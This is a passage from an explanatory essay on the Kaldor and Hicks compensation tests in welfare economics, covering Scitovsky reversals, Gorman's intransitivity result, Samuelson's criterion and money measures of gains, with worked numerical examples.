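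So far this is Pareto's criterion, and Hicks saw that few reforms would meet it. In a market economy almost any reform changes prices, which helps one side of the market and hurts the other. No simple reform could therefore count as a "permitted reorganisation", his term for one that makes nobody worse off. Hicks pointed out that one can always suppose that the government compensates the losers out of public revenue, and he redefined a permitted reorganisation as one that "will allow of compensation being paid" and still leave a net advantage. The new definition also covers reforms that harm people, as long as the government could have compensated them, even if it never does.

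This is Kaldor's test, and Hicks credited him with it. The reverse test now named after Hicks comes from his 1940 paper on how to value a nation's income. Writers who refer to "the Kaldor–Hicks test" often mean only the test in Kaldor's note.

### The two tests on a small case

Both tests compare the distribution of goods before a change, x, with the distribution after it, y. Let R(x) be the set of all distributions one could reach by redistributing the goods in x, and let R(y) be the same for y.

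- **Kaldor test:** the change from x to y passes if R(y) contains a Pareto improvement on x.
- **Hicks test:** the change from x to y passes if R(x) contains no Pareto improvement on y.

A change passes the Kaldor test if the gainers could compensate the losers out of the goods available after the change. It passes the Hicks test if the losers could not use the goods available before the change to bribe the gainers to give it up. A change therefore passes the Hicks test exactly when reversing it would fail the Kaldor test.

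Sharing out the goods differently here means transferring them at no cost while the totals stay fixed. The History of Economic Thought Website calls this the "strong" form of Kaldor's criterion, as opposed to a "weak" form that also lets production adjust.

Suppose Ann and Ben live on bread and eggs, and each ranks bundles by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of eggs. A reform doubles bread output and slightly reduces egg output, and most of the food goes to Ann.

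| | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 5 loaves, 5 eggs | 5 loaves, 5 eggs | 25 | 25 |
| After the reform | 15 loaves, 6 eggs | 5 loaves, 2 eggs | 90 | 10 |
| After the reform, with equal shares | 10 loaves, 4 eggs | 10 loaves, 4 eggs | 40 | 40 |

The reform is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben loses three eggs and gets nothing for them. It passes the Kaldor test, because Ann and Ben could share the new goods equally and both would prefer the result to what they had before.

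The reform also passes the Hicks test. To persuade Ann to give it up, Ben would have to give her a utility of at least 90 from the original ten loaves and ten eggs. She would need at least nine of each, since there are only ten of the other. That would leave Ben with at most one loaf and one egg, a utility of 1, which is less than the 10 he gets under the reform.

Like Pareto's criterion, both tests use only each person's own order of preference, and in that respect they do what Kaldor and Hicks wanted.

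The tests are much less useful once the goods are fixed. Suppose the reform has happened, and someone proposes moving from the unequal distribution in the second row to the equal one in the third. Both are efficient, since in each Ann and Ben would trade loaves for eggs at the same rate and so have no trade left that would benefit them both. The move fails the Kaldor test because no way of sharing 20 loaves and 8 eggs leaves Ann with her 90 and Ben with more than 10. The reverse move also fails. Both moves pass the Hicks test, since neither distribution leaves room for a Pareto improvement. Neither test ranks the two distributions, because each gives the same result in both directions.

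Pigou's transfer from rich to poor is a case of this kind. If £224 passes from a person with £900 to a person with £100 and nothing is lost, we can't use either test to judge whether the transfer is good. Hicks accepted that his welfare economics had a similar limit when applied to taxation. It could be used to identify taxes that interfere with efficient production, but not to find the method of raising revenue that involves the least sacrifice. He thought that was enough of an achievement in practice.

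### Could, but would not

The main ethical objection concerns people in Ben's position. In 1950, Little imagined a change that makes the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, but will not. In a passage quoted on the History of Economic Thought Website, he doubted that many people in England would agree that such a change necessarily made the community wealthier.

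Cayford (2023), in *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise*, gives a smaller case. Janet has a pie, her only food today, but she would give it up for a dollar because she badly needs the bus fare. Albert is well fed and has money to spare, so he would rather have the pie than a dollar. If he buys it for a dollar, both are better off. Suppose instead that someone takes the pie from Janet and gives it to Albert. He could still pay her the dollar, and both would be better off than they were at the start, so the taking passes the Kaldor test. If the pie is all Janet owns, the taking also passes the Hicks test, because she has nothing else to bribe Albert with to forgo it.

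As with the pies, whenever goods are inefficiently distributed to begin with, a decree that gives them all to one person passes both tests. It passes Kaldor's because the new owner could redistribute them so that everyone was better off than before. It passes Hicks's because nobody else can then be made better off except at the owner's expense. A mutually beneficial trade from the same starting point would also pass, and if it makes the distribution efficient, the tests give no reason to prefer it to the decree.

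Lecture slides from Duke University (2023) credit Hicks with the phrase "a perfectly objective test", and report the criticism that the test brings interpersonal comparisons in "through the back door." Both descriptions are partly right. Whether Ann could compensate Ben is a factual question that requires no comparison between them. But anyone who concludes that society is better off after the reform, even though Ann keeps everything, is making a comparison, because they believe that her gain outweighs his loss. The fact that she could have paid him is no evidence of this.

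### Paying the losers

One way to meet the objection is to make the gainers pay. If Ann and Ben end up with ten loaves and four eggs each, both prefer the result to what they had before, and nobody has to compare their utilities. But this package is acceptable because it is a Pareto improvement, so an economist who insists on payment has gone back to Pareto's criterion. The Kaldor test then only helps to identify reforms for which a suitable payment might exist. The reform meets Pareto's criterion only when combined with the payment, because on its own it still leaves Ben with two eggs.

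Cayford argues that Kaldor and Hicks intended compensation to be paid, and that later economists betrayed them by treating unpaid compensation as good enough. The texts contradict this account. Kaldor wrote that it was "quite sufficient" to show that compensation was possible, and according to *Welfare Economics* he explicitly rejected a rule that everyone must actually gain. Hicks wrote that he saw no ground for saying that compensation ought always to be given, because that was a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict. Cayford is much more convincing when he argues that, without comparing people, an economist can conclude that a reform has made them better off only if compensation is actually paid.

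Hicks cared about the losers. He complained that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to give all sound policy a bad name, and he advised economists to consider every reform together with a compensation scheme that would make it roughly harmless to the existing distribution. Because almost any such scheme would affect production, for instance through changes in taxation, he thought economists should work out the total effects of the reform and the scheme before endorsing either. He expected this to rule out many measures that promised only a small gain.

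The costs of paying compensation can be large enough to reverse the result. *Efficiency, inequality, and the costs of redistribution*, from the research organisation Equitable Growth, discusses a paper by the economist Hendren that raises this difficulty. The Kaldor–Hicks principle treats compensation as a lump sum, a payment that does not alter anyone's behaviour, whereas real taxes and benefits do. In the earlier example, the landlord loses £1,500 from repeal and the households gain £2,000. If the tax that pays him discourages work, so that every pound he receives costs the households £1.40, full compensation costs them £2,100, which is more than they gain. Repeal still passes the Kaldor test, but no payment that a government could actually make would leave everyone better off. This holds whenever the cost per pound is above about £1.33.

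Governments also have to find out who lost and how much, and people who expect compensation have reason to exaggerate their losses. The example assumed that every household saves £2. If some save only £1, a flat levy of £1.50 leaves them worse off. And once a reform is in place, the winners have little reason to give up any of their gains.

George Stigler objected in 1943 to compensating everyone who loses. *Welfare Economics* explains that this would require society to pension off its criminals, since they lose when it stops them. The article confines the compensation principle to cases in which the law does not already favour one side. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?* argues similarly that people who lose business to foreign competitors bear a cost of taking part in a competitive economy and lose nothing they were entitled to. It concludes that free trade needs no compensation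 to be efficient or ethically acceptable. Hicks discussed what he called the "hard-boiled" view that losers should have allowed for such risks. He thought this view was probably decisive for losses caused by new inventions, but warned that applying it everywhere would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

These are reasonable things to argue about, but an economist who avoids value judgements cannot settle any of them. One must decide what the landlord was entitled to before deciding whether he has a claim to £1,500.

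Tibor Scitovsky made a related point in 1941, arguing that economists who approve reforms only with compensation show a preference for the existing distribution of income. Cayford replies that the existing distribution is only a benchmark, just as measuring a rise in sea level requires a starting level but no attachment to it. Cayford is right that finding that nobody has lost implies nothing about whether the starting point was fair. But a rule of acting only on such findings does favour the existing distribution, as Scitovsky argued. Under that rule Pigou's transfer could never go ahead, however large the gap between rich and poor, because compensating the rich person would mean returning the £224.

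### Losing now and gaining later

Hicks offered a different defence in 1941. He argued that a society that consistently adopts reforms passing the test will produce more and more, and that people who lose from one reform may gain from others. In the long run, nearly everyone could be better off without anyone organising compensation.

Whether this works depends on how the losses fall. Suppose that each reform gives £3 to half the population and takes £2 from the other half, with the halves chosen at random each time. After one reform, half the people are worse off than at the start. After ten reforms, about 17 per cent are, and after a hundred, fewer than 2 per cent. On these assumptions Hicks's optimism is well founded, though later gains would do little for a household that the first £2 loss had ruined.

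But people with only a 30 per cent chance of being on the winning side lose 50p per reform on average, and can expect to be £50 down after a hundred. With these stakes, anyone whose chance of winning is below 40 per cent can expect to do worse the longer the policy continues. Little objected that nothing guarantees that the original losers will ever have their turn. *Welfare Economics* reports a stronger worry from Radomysler, who suggested in 1946 that constant use of the tests might reduce the purchasing power of the poor. A plausible mechanism is that the amount people can offer to bring about or stop a change depends on what they own, so someone who has lost from one reform is less able to stop the next.

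*Income Distribution, Value Judgments, and Welfare* (Fisher 1956) opens with a passage that treats the choice of such a rule as a pragmatic, tactical question, to be answered by an "expectation or hope" about the rule's cumulative effects. If the hope comes true for everyone, the whole series of reforms is a Pareto improvement, and there is nothing left to object to. Whether it does in a particular society is a factual question, which economists could investigate by following the same people through several reforms. If the hope comes true only for most people, somebody still has to decide whether their gains justify the losses of the rest.

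### Efficiency without distribution

In phrases that Cayford quotes, Kaldor defended his test by saying that his argument justified Pigou's division of welfare economics into a part about production and a part about distribution, and he called production "far the more important part." Economists would establish that a reform left more to distribute, and politicians would decide who got it. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, likewise concludes that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. To guard against contradictory results, he also proposes calculating whether compensation would be possible in an imaginary economy with less productive capacity than the real one.

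This is the best of the defences, because it gives up the claim that Little attacked. An economist who reports that the reform passes is claiming only that there is now enough food to make both Ann and Ben better off, not that they are better off in total. This is worth knowing, because before the reform no way of sharing ten loaves and ten eggs could have given each of them a utility of 40. A government that cares about Ben has a reason to want the reform, provided that it then helps him.

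But Kaldor wanted more from the test. He said that economists need only show that compensation is possible to make their case for a policy, and making a case for a policy means recommending it. If distribution is the other half of the question, answering the production half is not enough, and an economist who avoids value judgements cannot say that production is the more important half.

Leaving distribution to politics is also less neutral than it sounds. Neither test could rank Pigou's transfer when it cost nothing. Suppose it costs £1 to administer, leaving the rich person with £676 and the poor one with £323. The total falls from £1,000 to £999, and the transfer fails both tests, because no division of £999 can restore what both people had, while the original £1,000 could have given each of them more than the transfer does. Abolishing the transfer passes both tests. Every real transfer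 costs something, so an economist who treats the tests as sufficient will oppose all redistribution undertaken for its own sake, however poor the people it helps. As a measure of efficiency, the result is harmless, because it shows only that £1 has been lost and leaves open whether moving £224 to a poor person is worth that £1.

Hicks saw that people would not keep the two questions separate for long. An economist who deplored a reform's redistribution would pay "lip-service" to its efficiency but probably reject it in practice, and could then easily come to judge policies by their distributive justice alone. Hicks therefore wanted economists to consider a reform and its compensation together.

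Glick and Lozada (2025) think the error on free trade has mostly been in the opposite direction. They argue that the standard defence relies on potential compensation, assumes away distribution and equates total surplus with social welfare. They also argue that textbooks confidently claim net benefits but say little about lasting harm to workers.

Hicks ended his 1939 paper by claiming that welfare economics was now secure and immune from positivist criticism. He returned to the measurement of social income in 1958 and 1981. Chiodi and Ditta (1999), in *Hicks's Valuation of Social income*, trace that work and conclude that nobody can value a society's income independently of political and ethical considerations or the purpose of the valuation.

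According to *Welfare Economics*, Little refused in 1950 to accept a compensation test as a definition of greater welfare, real income or efficiency, and proposed to use it as one of two requirements. The other was that the change bring about a satisfactory distribution of welfare. Ann and Ben's reform meets the first requirement. Applying the second means judging whether it is acceptable for Ann to have fifteen loaves and six eggs while Ben has five loaves and two eggs, which nobody can do without comparing the two people.

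## How can a compensation test approve a change and also its reversal?

The Kaldor test can approve a change and then, once the government has made it, approve going back. Economists call this a Scitovsky reversal. Scitovsky found this fault nine years before Little objected to what the compensation tests allow to happen to the losers. It would matter even to an economist who did not care about the losers.

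### One of each or two of either

In 1980 the legal philosopher Jules Coleman used a small example of a reversal to argue that the Kaldor test is not a useful basis for decisions. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) repeat the example in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* to answer him. Mr 1 and Ms 2 own units of two goods, X and Y, and each would rather have one unit of each good than two of either. A project turns one of Mr 1's units of X into a unit of Y for Ms 2.

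| | Mr 1 has | Ms 2 has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 2 X | 1 Y |
| After the project | 1 X | 2 Y |
| After, if Ms 2 gave Mr 1 one Y | 1 X and 1 Y | 1 Y |
| Before, if Mr 1 gave Ms 2 one X | 1 X | 1 X and 1 Y |

The project is not a Pareto improvement, because Mr 1 loses a unit of X. But Ms 2 could give him one of her two units of Y. He would then have one of each good, which he prefers to the two units of X he started with, and she would be back to the one unit of Y she started with. The project therefore passes the Kaldor test.

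Now suppose the project has gone ahead and someone proposes to undo it. Ms 2 would lose a unit of Y, and Mr 1 would get his second X back. He could give that X to her. She would then have one of each good, which she prefers to the two units of Y she has now, and he would still have one X. Undoing the project therefore also passes the test.

An economist who recommended every change that passed the test would tell the government to carry out the project, undo it and then carry it out again. The contradiction arises even though the test has been applied correctly and neither person's tastes have changed.

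### Crossing frontiers

A utility possibility frontier shows the best combinations of utilities that redistribution can reach from a given total of goods. For two people, it can be drawn on a graph with one person's utility on each axis. It slopes downwards because, once nothing is wasted, one person can gain only if the other loses. The History of Economic Thought Website credits the idea to the French economist Maurice Allais in 1943 and, independently, to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who drew such a frontier in 1950. The utilities can be purely ordinal, because relabelling them stretches the axes but cannot move a point across a frontier or stop two frontiers from crossing.

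To see the frontiers in Coleman's example, we have to know how each person ranks a single X against a single Y. Suppose that Mr 1 prefers X and Ms 2 prefers Y, and give each of them these utilities:

- 5 for one unit of each good
- 4 for two units of the good they prefer
- 3 for two units of the other good
- 2 for one unit of the good they prefer
- 1 for one unit of the other good

Mr 1 then has a utility of 4 before the project and Ms 2 has 2. Afterwards he has 2 and she has 4. The table shows the highest utility each of them could reach with each total of goods if the other has at least 2.

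| | Most that Mr 1 could have | Most that Ms 2 could have |
|---|---|---|
| From the goods before (2 X, 1 Y) | 4 | 5 |
| From the goods after (1 X, 2 Y) | 5 | 4 |

The two frontiers cross because the later goods are better for making Mr 1 well off and the earlier goods are better for making Ms 2 well off. But Mr 1 does well before the project, and Ms 2 does well after it. The project and its reversal both pass the test because, in each state, the better-placed person could do better still with the other state's goods, without making anyone worse off.

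Lozada (2021), in a draft paper on cost-benefit analysis, quotes a remark by the economists Donald Keenan and Arthur Snow that explains how the Kaldor test can approve both a project and its reversal. The test compares one distribution with every possible distribution of a new total of goods, not with a single alternative. To test the project, we compare the actual distribution before it with every possible distribution of the goods available after it. To test the reversal, we compare the actual distribution after the project with every possible distribution of the goods available before it. Because these comparisons differ, the result of one does not determine the result of the other.

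Paying the compensation would break the loop. If Ms 2 really gave Mr 1 a unit of Y, his utility would be 5 and hers 2. No division of two units of X and one of Y could match both utilities. Giving him one of each would leave her with an X, which she likes less than her Y, so going back would fail the test.

### Scitovsky's paper and the double test

Scitovsky made his case in 1941 with a diagram of two people and two goods. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, the change he drew increases the total of one good and reduces the total of the other. The distributions before and after the change are both Pareto-efficient given the goods available. He showed that the Kaldor test approved both the change and its reversal, and called this an "absurd result".

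He made both distributions efficient because reversals are much easier to produce when goods are distributed inefficiently. Lozada proves that, when the total quantities of goods are fixed, any move away from an inefficient distribution passes the Kaldor test. So if two distributions of the same goods are both inefficient, moving from either one to the other passes. Taken literally, the test even counts an inefficient distribution as an improvement on itself, because the goods could be redistributed in a better way.

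Lozada also proves that a move to a larger total of goods passes even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben each start again with five loaves and five eggs, and their utilities are still loaves times eggs. A reform adds one loaf and one egg to the total, but leaves Ann with ten loaves and one egg and Ben with one loaf and ten eggs. Each person's utility falls from 25 to 10. The reform passes the Kaldor test because equal shares of the larger total would give each of them about 30. Reversing the reform also passes, since it is a Pareto improvement.

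Scitovsky's remedy was the double test, which requires a change to pass both the Kaldor test and the Hicks test. The gainers must be able to compensate the losers, and the losers must be unable to bribe the gainers to forgo the change.

The double test cannot approve both a change and its reversal, because a change passes the Hicks test only if going back would fail the Kaldor test. It also rejects the badly shared loaves and eggs. In Coleman's example, it approves neither the project nor its reversal. An economist who recommends only changes that pass would therefore keep whichever of the two states came first.

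### Three changes in a circle

A usable ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if z is better than y and y is better than x, then z is better than x. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test does not guarantee this, so an economist who applied it consistently could still reach inconsistent judgements. Gorman felt sure that many economists already knew such results, but thought they were not generally known.

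Take three policies, x, y and z. Each produces an actual pair of utilities for Ann and Ben, and redistribution could turn it into one other pair.

| Policy | Actual utilities (Ann, Ben) | Reachable by redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 5 | 6, 2 |
| y | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| z | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

A move from x to y passes the Kaldor test because redistribution from y can reach 2 for Ann and 6 for Ben, which is better for both than the 1 and 5 they have under x. It also passes the Hicks test because each pair available under x would leave one of them worse off than the 3 they each have under y. The pair 1 and 5 would be worse for Ann, and 6 and 2 would be worse for Ben.

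Next, z beats y. Redistribution under z can reach 4 and 4, which is better for both people than 3 and 3. Nothing available under y can match the 5 that Ann gets under z, since she could have at most 3.

The double test is not transitive, because y beats x and z beats y, but x beats z. A move from z to x passes both tests. Redistribution under x can reach 6 and 2, which is better for both people than the 5 and 1 they have under z, and redistribution under z can give Ben at most 4, which is less than the 5 he has under x. Following the test therefore takes Ann and Ben from x to y to z and back to x. If each change costs something to carry out, they return to x poorer than they started.

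The order of comparison then determines the outcome. A committee that compares x with y and then compares the winner with z will choose z. If it starts with y and z it will choose x, and if it starts with x and z it will choose y. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three chosen without breaking the rule.

Transitivity can also fail without creating a circle. The History of Economic Thought Website shows a case in which G beats D and D beats F, but the double test cannot rank G against F. An economist who compared only neighbouring pairs might wrongly conclude that G was better than F.

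Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow described three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers cold war, then hot war, then disarmament, and the third prefers hot war, then disarmament, then cold war. Disarmament beats cold war, cold war beats hot war, and hot war beats disarmament, each by two votes to one. Arrow treated this and Scitovsky's reversal as examples of the same problem, in which a rule for combining people's preferences fails to put the alternatives in order.

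### Samuelson's whole frontiers

Samuelson thought that Scitovsky had not gone far enough, because the double test still depends on the actual distribution. In Coleman's example, the test does not approve the project alone, but it does approve the project together with a gift of one Y from Ms 2 to Mr 1. The gift changes neither the total of goods nor what people could do with it. If the question is which total of goods offers better possibilities, the answer should not depend on whether the gift takes place.

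Paul Samuelson proposed in 1950 that the comparison should cover "the totality of all possible positions in each situation". His criterion ranks one situation above another only if its whole utility possibility frontier lies outside the other's. For any distribution of utilities people could reach in the worse situation, the better one then offers a distribution that makes everyone better off. A chain of frontiers, each lying outside the next, cannot lead back to the first, so the criterion avoids both reversals and cycles.

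Some reforms pass, such as the earlier one that replaced Ann and Ben's ten loaves and ten eggs with twenty loaves and eight eggs. With equal shares, each person's utility rose from 25 to 40. A person with any other share of the total would gain by the same proportion, so the new frontier lies outside the old one even though there are fewer eggs.

This works because Ann and Ben have the same tastes. In a country where millions of people like both foods and one person cares only about eggs, the best anyone could do for that person is to hand over all the eggs, and after the reform there are fewer of them. At that end, the old frontier lies outside the new one. The frontiers therefore cross, and Samuelson's criterion cannot rank the two totals, however much bread the reform adds. Just as a single actual loser prevents approval under Pareto's criterion, a single person with unusual tastes can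 block approval under Samuelson's, even if nobody would ever consider the distribution that makes those tastes matter.

The criterion gives a clear answer when there is more of some goods and no less of any other, but it often gives none when some goods become scarcer. It cannot rank Coleman's two states or any two of the policies x, y and z. It also requires a great deal of information. According to the History of Economic Thought Website, one would need to know people's preferences across every hypothetical reallocation of goods.

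A situation that passes may also be better for nobody. The eleven loaves and eleven eggs that Ann and Ben shared so badly pass Samuelson's criterion against the original ten of each, although both people are worse off. Gravel (2001), in *On the difficulty of combining actual and potential criteria for an increase*, studies this kind of conflict with the Pareto principle alongside the intransitivity of the compensation tests. According to Gravel, avoiding these problems in a standard economic setting amounts to requiring that utility possibility frontiers do not cross, a condition Gorman had already stated. This is enough when people waste nothing in sharing out the goods, because every distribution then lies on its own frontier and the frontiers are nested. A distribution that is better for everyone must lie on a frontier further out, so a series of such improvements cannot end where it started.

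### How often do reversals happen?

Just and colleagues argued in 2012 that economists need not worry about reversals, first because both states in Coleman's example waste resources. Suppose X is wheat, Y is cotton, and an acre of land grows one unit of either. Before the project, the farmers could replant one acre of wheat with cotton and give the cotton to Mr 1, who would then have one of each while Ms 2 kept her cotton. After the project, they could replant an acre of cotton with wheat and give the wheat to Ms 2. Both outcomes are efficient, and neither passes the Kaldor test against the other, so there is no reversal.

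If the efficient outcomes are available, there is no point in choosing between Coleman's two states, but the economist still has to choose between the efficient outcomes. One gives Mr 1 a unit of each good and the other gives Ms 2 a unit of each, and the test cannot rank them. Just and colleagues also accept that reversals remain relevant where nobody can reach an efficient state, for instance where a market fails and the government cannot correct it. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis in such cases.

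Their main claim was that when a policy only moves the economy between combinations of goods it could already produce, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they grow richer. For each person, they considered the most that person would pay to have the change and the least that person would accept to go without it. Both amounts are negative for someone who loses from the change. The change passes the Kaldor test if the first amounts add up to more than zero across everyone, and undoing it passes if the second amounts add up to less than zero. They assumed that for a normal good, which people buy more of as they grow richer, nobody would accept less than they would pay. If so, the second sum cannot be negative when the first is positive.

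Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2013) withdrew this claim a year later in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*. They explained that the relation between the two amounts holds in a model with only consumers, but not in general when the model includes production. They drew a reversal in which both goods were normal for both people. They then offered a narrower reason to expect reversals to be rare, arguing that a reversal requires each person's luxury to be the other's necessity. A luxury is a good that takes a growing share of a person's spending as income rises, and a necessity takes a shrinking share. They thought such opposite tastes highly unlikely, and suggested that this was why empirical studies rarely if ever find the paradox.

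Another example with Ann and Ben shows that this condition is also too strong. Ann now ranks bundles by the number of loaves squared times the number of eggs, and Ben by the number of loaves times the number of eggs squared. At any prices and any income, Ann spends two-thirds of her money on bread and Ben spends one-third, so neither good is a luxury or a necessity for either of them. The economy can always produce one more egg by giving up one loaf.

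| | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old state | 4 loaves, 1 egg | 8 loaves, 8 eggs | 16 | 512 |
| New state | 8 loaves, 8 eggs | 1 loaf, 4 eggs | 512 | 16 |
| New goods, shared differently | 3 loaves, 2 eggs | 6 loaves, 10 eggs | 18 | 600 |
| Old goods, shared differently | 10 loaves, 6 eggs | 2 loaves, 3 eggs | 600 | 18 |

The change replaces three loaves with three eggs and moves most of the food from Ben to Ann. It passes the Kaldor test because the third row is better for both people than the first. Reversing the change also passes, because the fourth row is better for both than the second. Both goods are normal, production possibilities are fixed, and each distribution is efficient for the goods available.

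The erratum is right that the rate at which the economy can turn one good into the other, here one for one, has to lie between the rates at which people would trade the goods in the two states. In the old state, a loaf is worth half an egg to both Ann and Ben, so giving up three loaves for three eggs is worthwhile. In the new state, a loaf is worth two eggs, so trading the eggs back for the loaves is worthwhile too. But this change in the rate need not involve luxuries or necessities. It can happen simply because someone who likes bread has become rich and someone who likes eggs has become poor.

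A better reason to expect few reversals is that most projects hardly change relative prices. Keenan and Snow, in another passage that Lozada quotes, state that a change can pass the Kaldor test only if the new total of goods costs more than the old total at the old prices. By the same reasoning, undoing the change can pass only if the old total costs more at the new prices. Both can pass, then, only if prices move far enough to change which total is worth more. A new footbridge will not move prices that far unless its benefits barely exceed its costs. A reform such as the repeal of the Corn Laws might, because it changes the price of food and moves income between landlords and everyone else.

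One could turn this into a rule and approve a change only if the new total is worth more at both the old and the new prices. Gorman showed that this rule, the double index number criterion, is not transitive either.

New technology can also produce reversals, but Just and colleagues argue that it does so only when it lets the economy make more of one good and less of another than before. Even then, they say, a government can usually introduce the technology on a larger or smaller scale. If it compares the best combinations of goods available across all scales, as they say it should, the reversals disappear. The erratum maintains this argument for technologies that can be divided. The argument is reasonable for road repairs, which a council can extend street by street, but less so for a dam, which has to be built whole or not at all.

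The empirical record counts for less than it seems to. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, conclude that the occurrence of reversals is "severely limited", and the erratum cites their work as evidence. But a study that values a project only from its starting point cannot find a reversal, since finding one requires running the test in the other direction as well. (Economists who add up gains in money face a further inconsistency, which Robin Boadway found in 1974 and which can arise even where the Kaldor test is consistent.)

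### Does it matter if they are rare?

Some critics think it doesn't matter how often reversals occur. Just and colleagues quote the legal scholar Richard Markovits, who argued in 2008 that a reversal would make the same policy both economically efficient and inefficient, so the test cannot be a correct account of efficiency. They also quote Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, two lawyers who favour cost-benefit analysis but wrote in 1999 that even if a reversal will not occur, "its possibility haunts the entire project".

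Arrow had put the objection more exactly. He granted that the paradox "need not occur", since it depends on people's preferences. But he argued that unless the troublesome preferences can be ruled out by assumption, both majority voting and the compensation test are unsatisfactory ways of working out what a society prefers. Finding that such preferences are uncommon would not satisfy that condition.

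Whether this defeats the Kaldor test depends on what one claims for it. If the claim is that passing the test makes a change better for society, one genuine reversal refutes it, because two states cannot each be better than the other. A reversal would also weaken Kaldor's case for repealing the Corn Laws, because an economist could argue equally well for repeal and then, once Parliament had agreed, for bringing the laws back.

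A test can approve both a change and its reversal without contradiction if passing means only that the new goods could have made everyone better off than they were. Coleman's two people could both do at least as well from the later goods as they actually did before, and one could do better. They could also both do at least as well from the earlier goods as they actually did afterwards, and again one could do better. Both facts can be accepted as descriptions of what the goods make possible, and a contradiction arises only when an economist turns each into a recommendation.

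How rarely reversals occur does matter to an agency that uses the test as a rule of thumb. Adler and Posner thought it was wrong to conclude from reversals and similar defects that agencies should not use cost-benefit analysis to choose projects. An agency can also check for a reversal by applying the Hicks test to the same pair of options, and hold off on the change if the two tests disagree. Cycles are harder to guard against, because every comparison in a cycle passes both tests. The agency would have to compare all the options, including some that nobody has proposed yet.

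Schmitz and Zerbe no longer use the compensation principle to defend cost-benefit analysis. They instead apply the Pareto principle to a whole portfolio of projects, a defence close to the one Hicks gave in 1941. An occasional reversal would do little harm to such a portfolio, but both defences depend on how the losses are distributed.

Just and colleagues attribute another solution to the economist E. J. Mishan. The ambiguity disappears if an economist has a rule for preferring one distribution of income to another. With such a rule, one could choose between Coleman's states by deciding whether Mr 1 or Ms 2 should have the larger share, which requires comparing the two people.

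## Does adding up gains and losses in money solve the problem?

Officials deciding whether to build a bypass use cost-benefit analysis instead of working through every possible way of sharing out the country's goods. This analysis applies the Kaldor test in money terms. Analysts estimate each person's gain or loss in pounds, add up the amounts and recommend the project if the total is positive.

The economists Richard Layard and Stephen Glaister, in their *Introduction* to the subject, describe two steps. The analyst first values the effect on each person as that person would, by finding out what they would pay to get the benefit or avoid the cost. The analyst then uses these amounts to work out how the welfare of society has changed. Most of the practical difficulty lies in the first step, because people's answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable and their behaviour is hard to interpret.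 The second step can go wrong even if every individual amount is correct, although it looks like simple addition.

### Two prices for one change

Hicks defined two ways to measure, in money, how much a person gains from a change. The compensating variation is the amount one could take from the person after the change and still leave them as well off as before. It is negative for someone who loses from the change, because they would have to receive money. The equivalent variation is the amount one would have to give the person instead of the change to make them as well off as the change would.

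Suppose Ann has £100 a week, spends half of it on bread whatever the price, and ranks her options by multiplying the number of loaves by the pounds she spends on other things. The price of a loaf falls from £4 to £1.

| | Ann buys | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Loaf at £4, income £100 | 12.5 loaves, £50 of other things | 625 |
| Loaf at £1, income £100 | 50 loaves, £50 of other things | 2,500 |
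| Loaf at £1, income £50 | 25 loaves, £25 of other things | 625 |
| Loaf at £4, income £200 | 25 loaves, £100 of other things | 2,500 |

After the price of bread falls, taking £50 from Ann would leave her as well off as she was before the fall, so her compensating variation is £50. If the price stayed high, she would need an extra £100 to be as well off as the price cut would make her, so her equivalent variation is £100.

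The first measure suits the Kaldor test, because £50 is the most that Ann could pay to people who lost from the price cut. The second suits the Hicks test, because £100 is the smallest bribe that would persuade her to forgo the cut. Undoing a change swaps the two measures and reverses their signs. If the price goes back up to £4, Ann's compensating variation is minus £100, so cutting the price and then restoring it counts as a gain of £50 and a loss of £100, even though she ends up where she began. The article in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law says this "should puzzle and disturb the reader."

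The gap is small when the change is small. Otherwise it can be wide, partly because people can't pay more than they have, while there is no limit on what they might need to receive. For this reason, Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, prefers the term "willingness and ability to pay". Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two amounts can differ widely even when people's preferences are consistent. Many textbooks in environmental economics nonetheless teach that the amounts should be close, and some economists attribute the large gaps found in experiments to a psychological attachment to what one already owns.

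### Adam and Eve change places

A positive total of gains and losses in money does not guarantee that the gainers could compensate the losers. Boadway (1974), in *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, showed that the total can be positive for both a change and its reversal even when neither passes the Kaldor test. Cost-benefit analysis has this fault in addition to the Scitovsky reversals it shares with the Kaldor test.

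To illustrate his finding, suppose Adam and Eve share one unit of good A and one unit of good B. Adam always spends four fifths of his income on A and the rest on B, and Eve does the opposite. Nothing is produced or destroyed. Adam has a quarter of the total income in state x and three quarters in state y, and the price of B is 1 in both.

There is only one unit of A, so its price equals total spending on it. In state x, Adam spends four fifths of his quarter of total income on A, and Eve spends one fifth of her three quarters, which together make 35 per cent of total income. The other 65 per cent buys the unit of B, which costs 1, so total income is 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 and A costs 0.54. In state y, 65 per cent of total income goes to A and 35 per cent to B, so total income is 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86 and A costs 1.86.

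| | State x | State y |
|---|---|---|
| Price of A | 0.538 | 1.857 |
| Adam's income | 0.385 | 2.143 |
| Eve's income | 1.154 | 0.714 |
| Adam has | 0.57 of A, 0.08 of B | 0.92 of A, 0.43 of B |
| Eve has | 0.43 of A, 0.92 of B | 0.08 of A, 0.57 of B |

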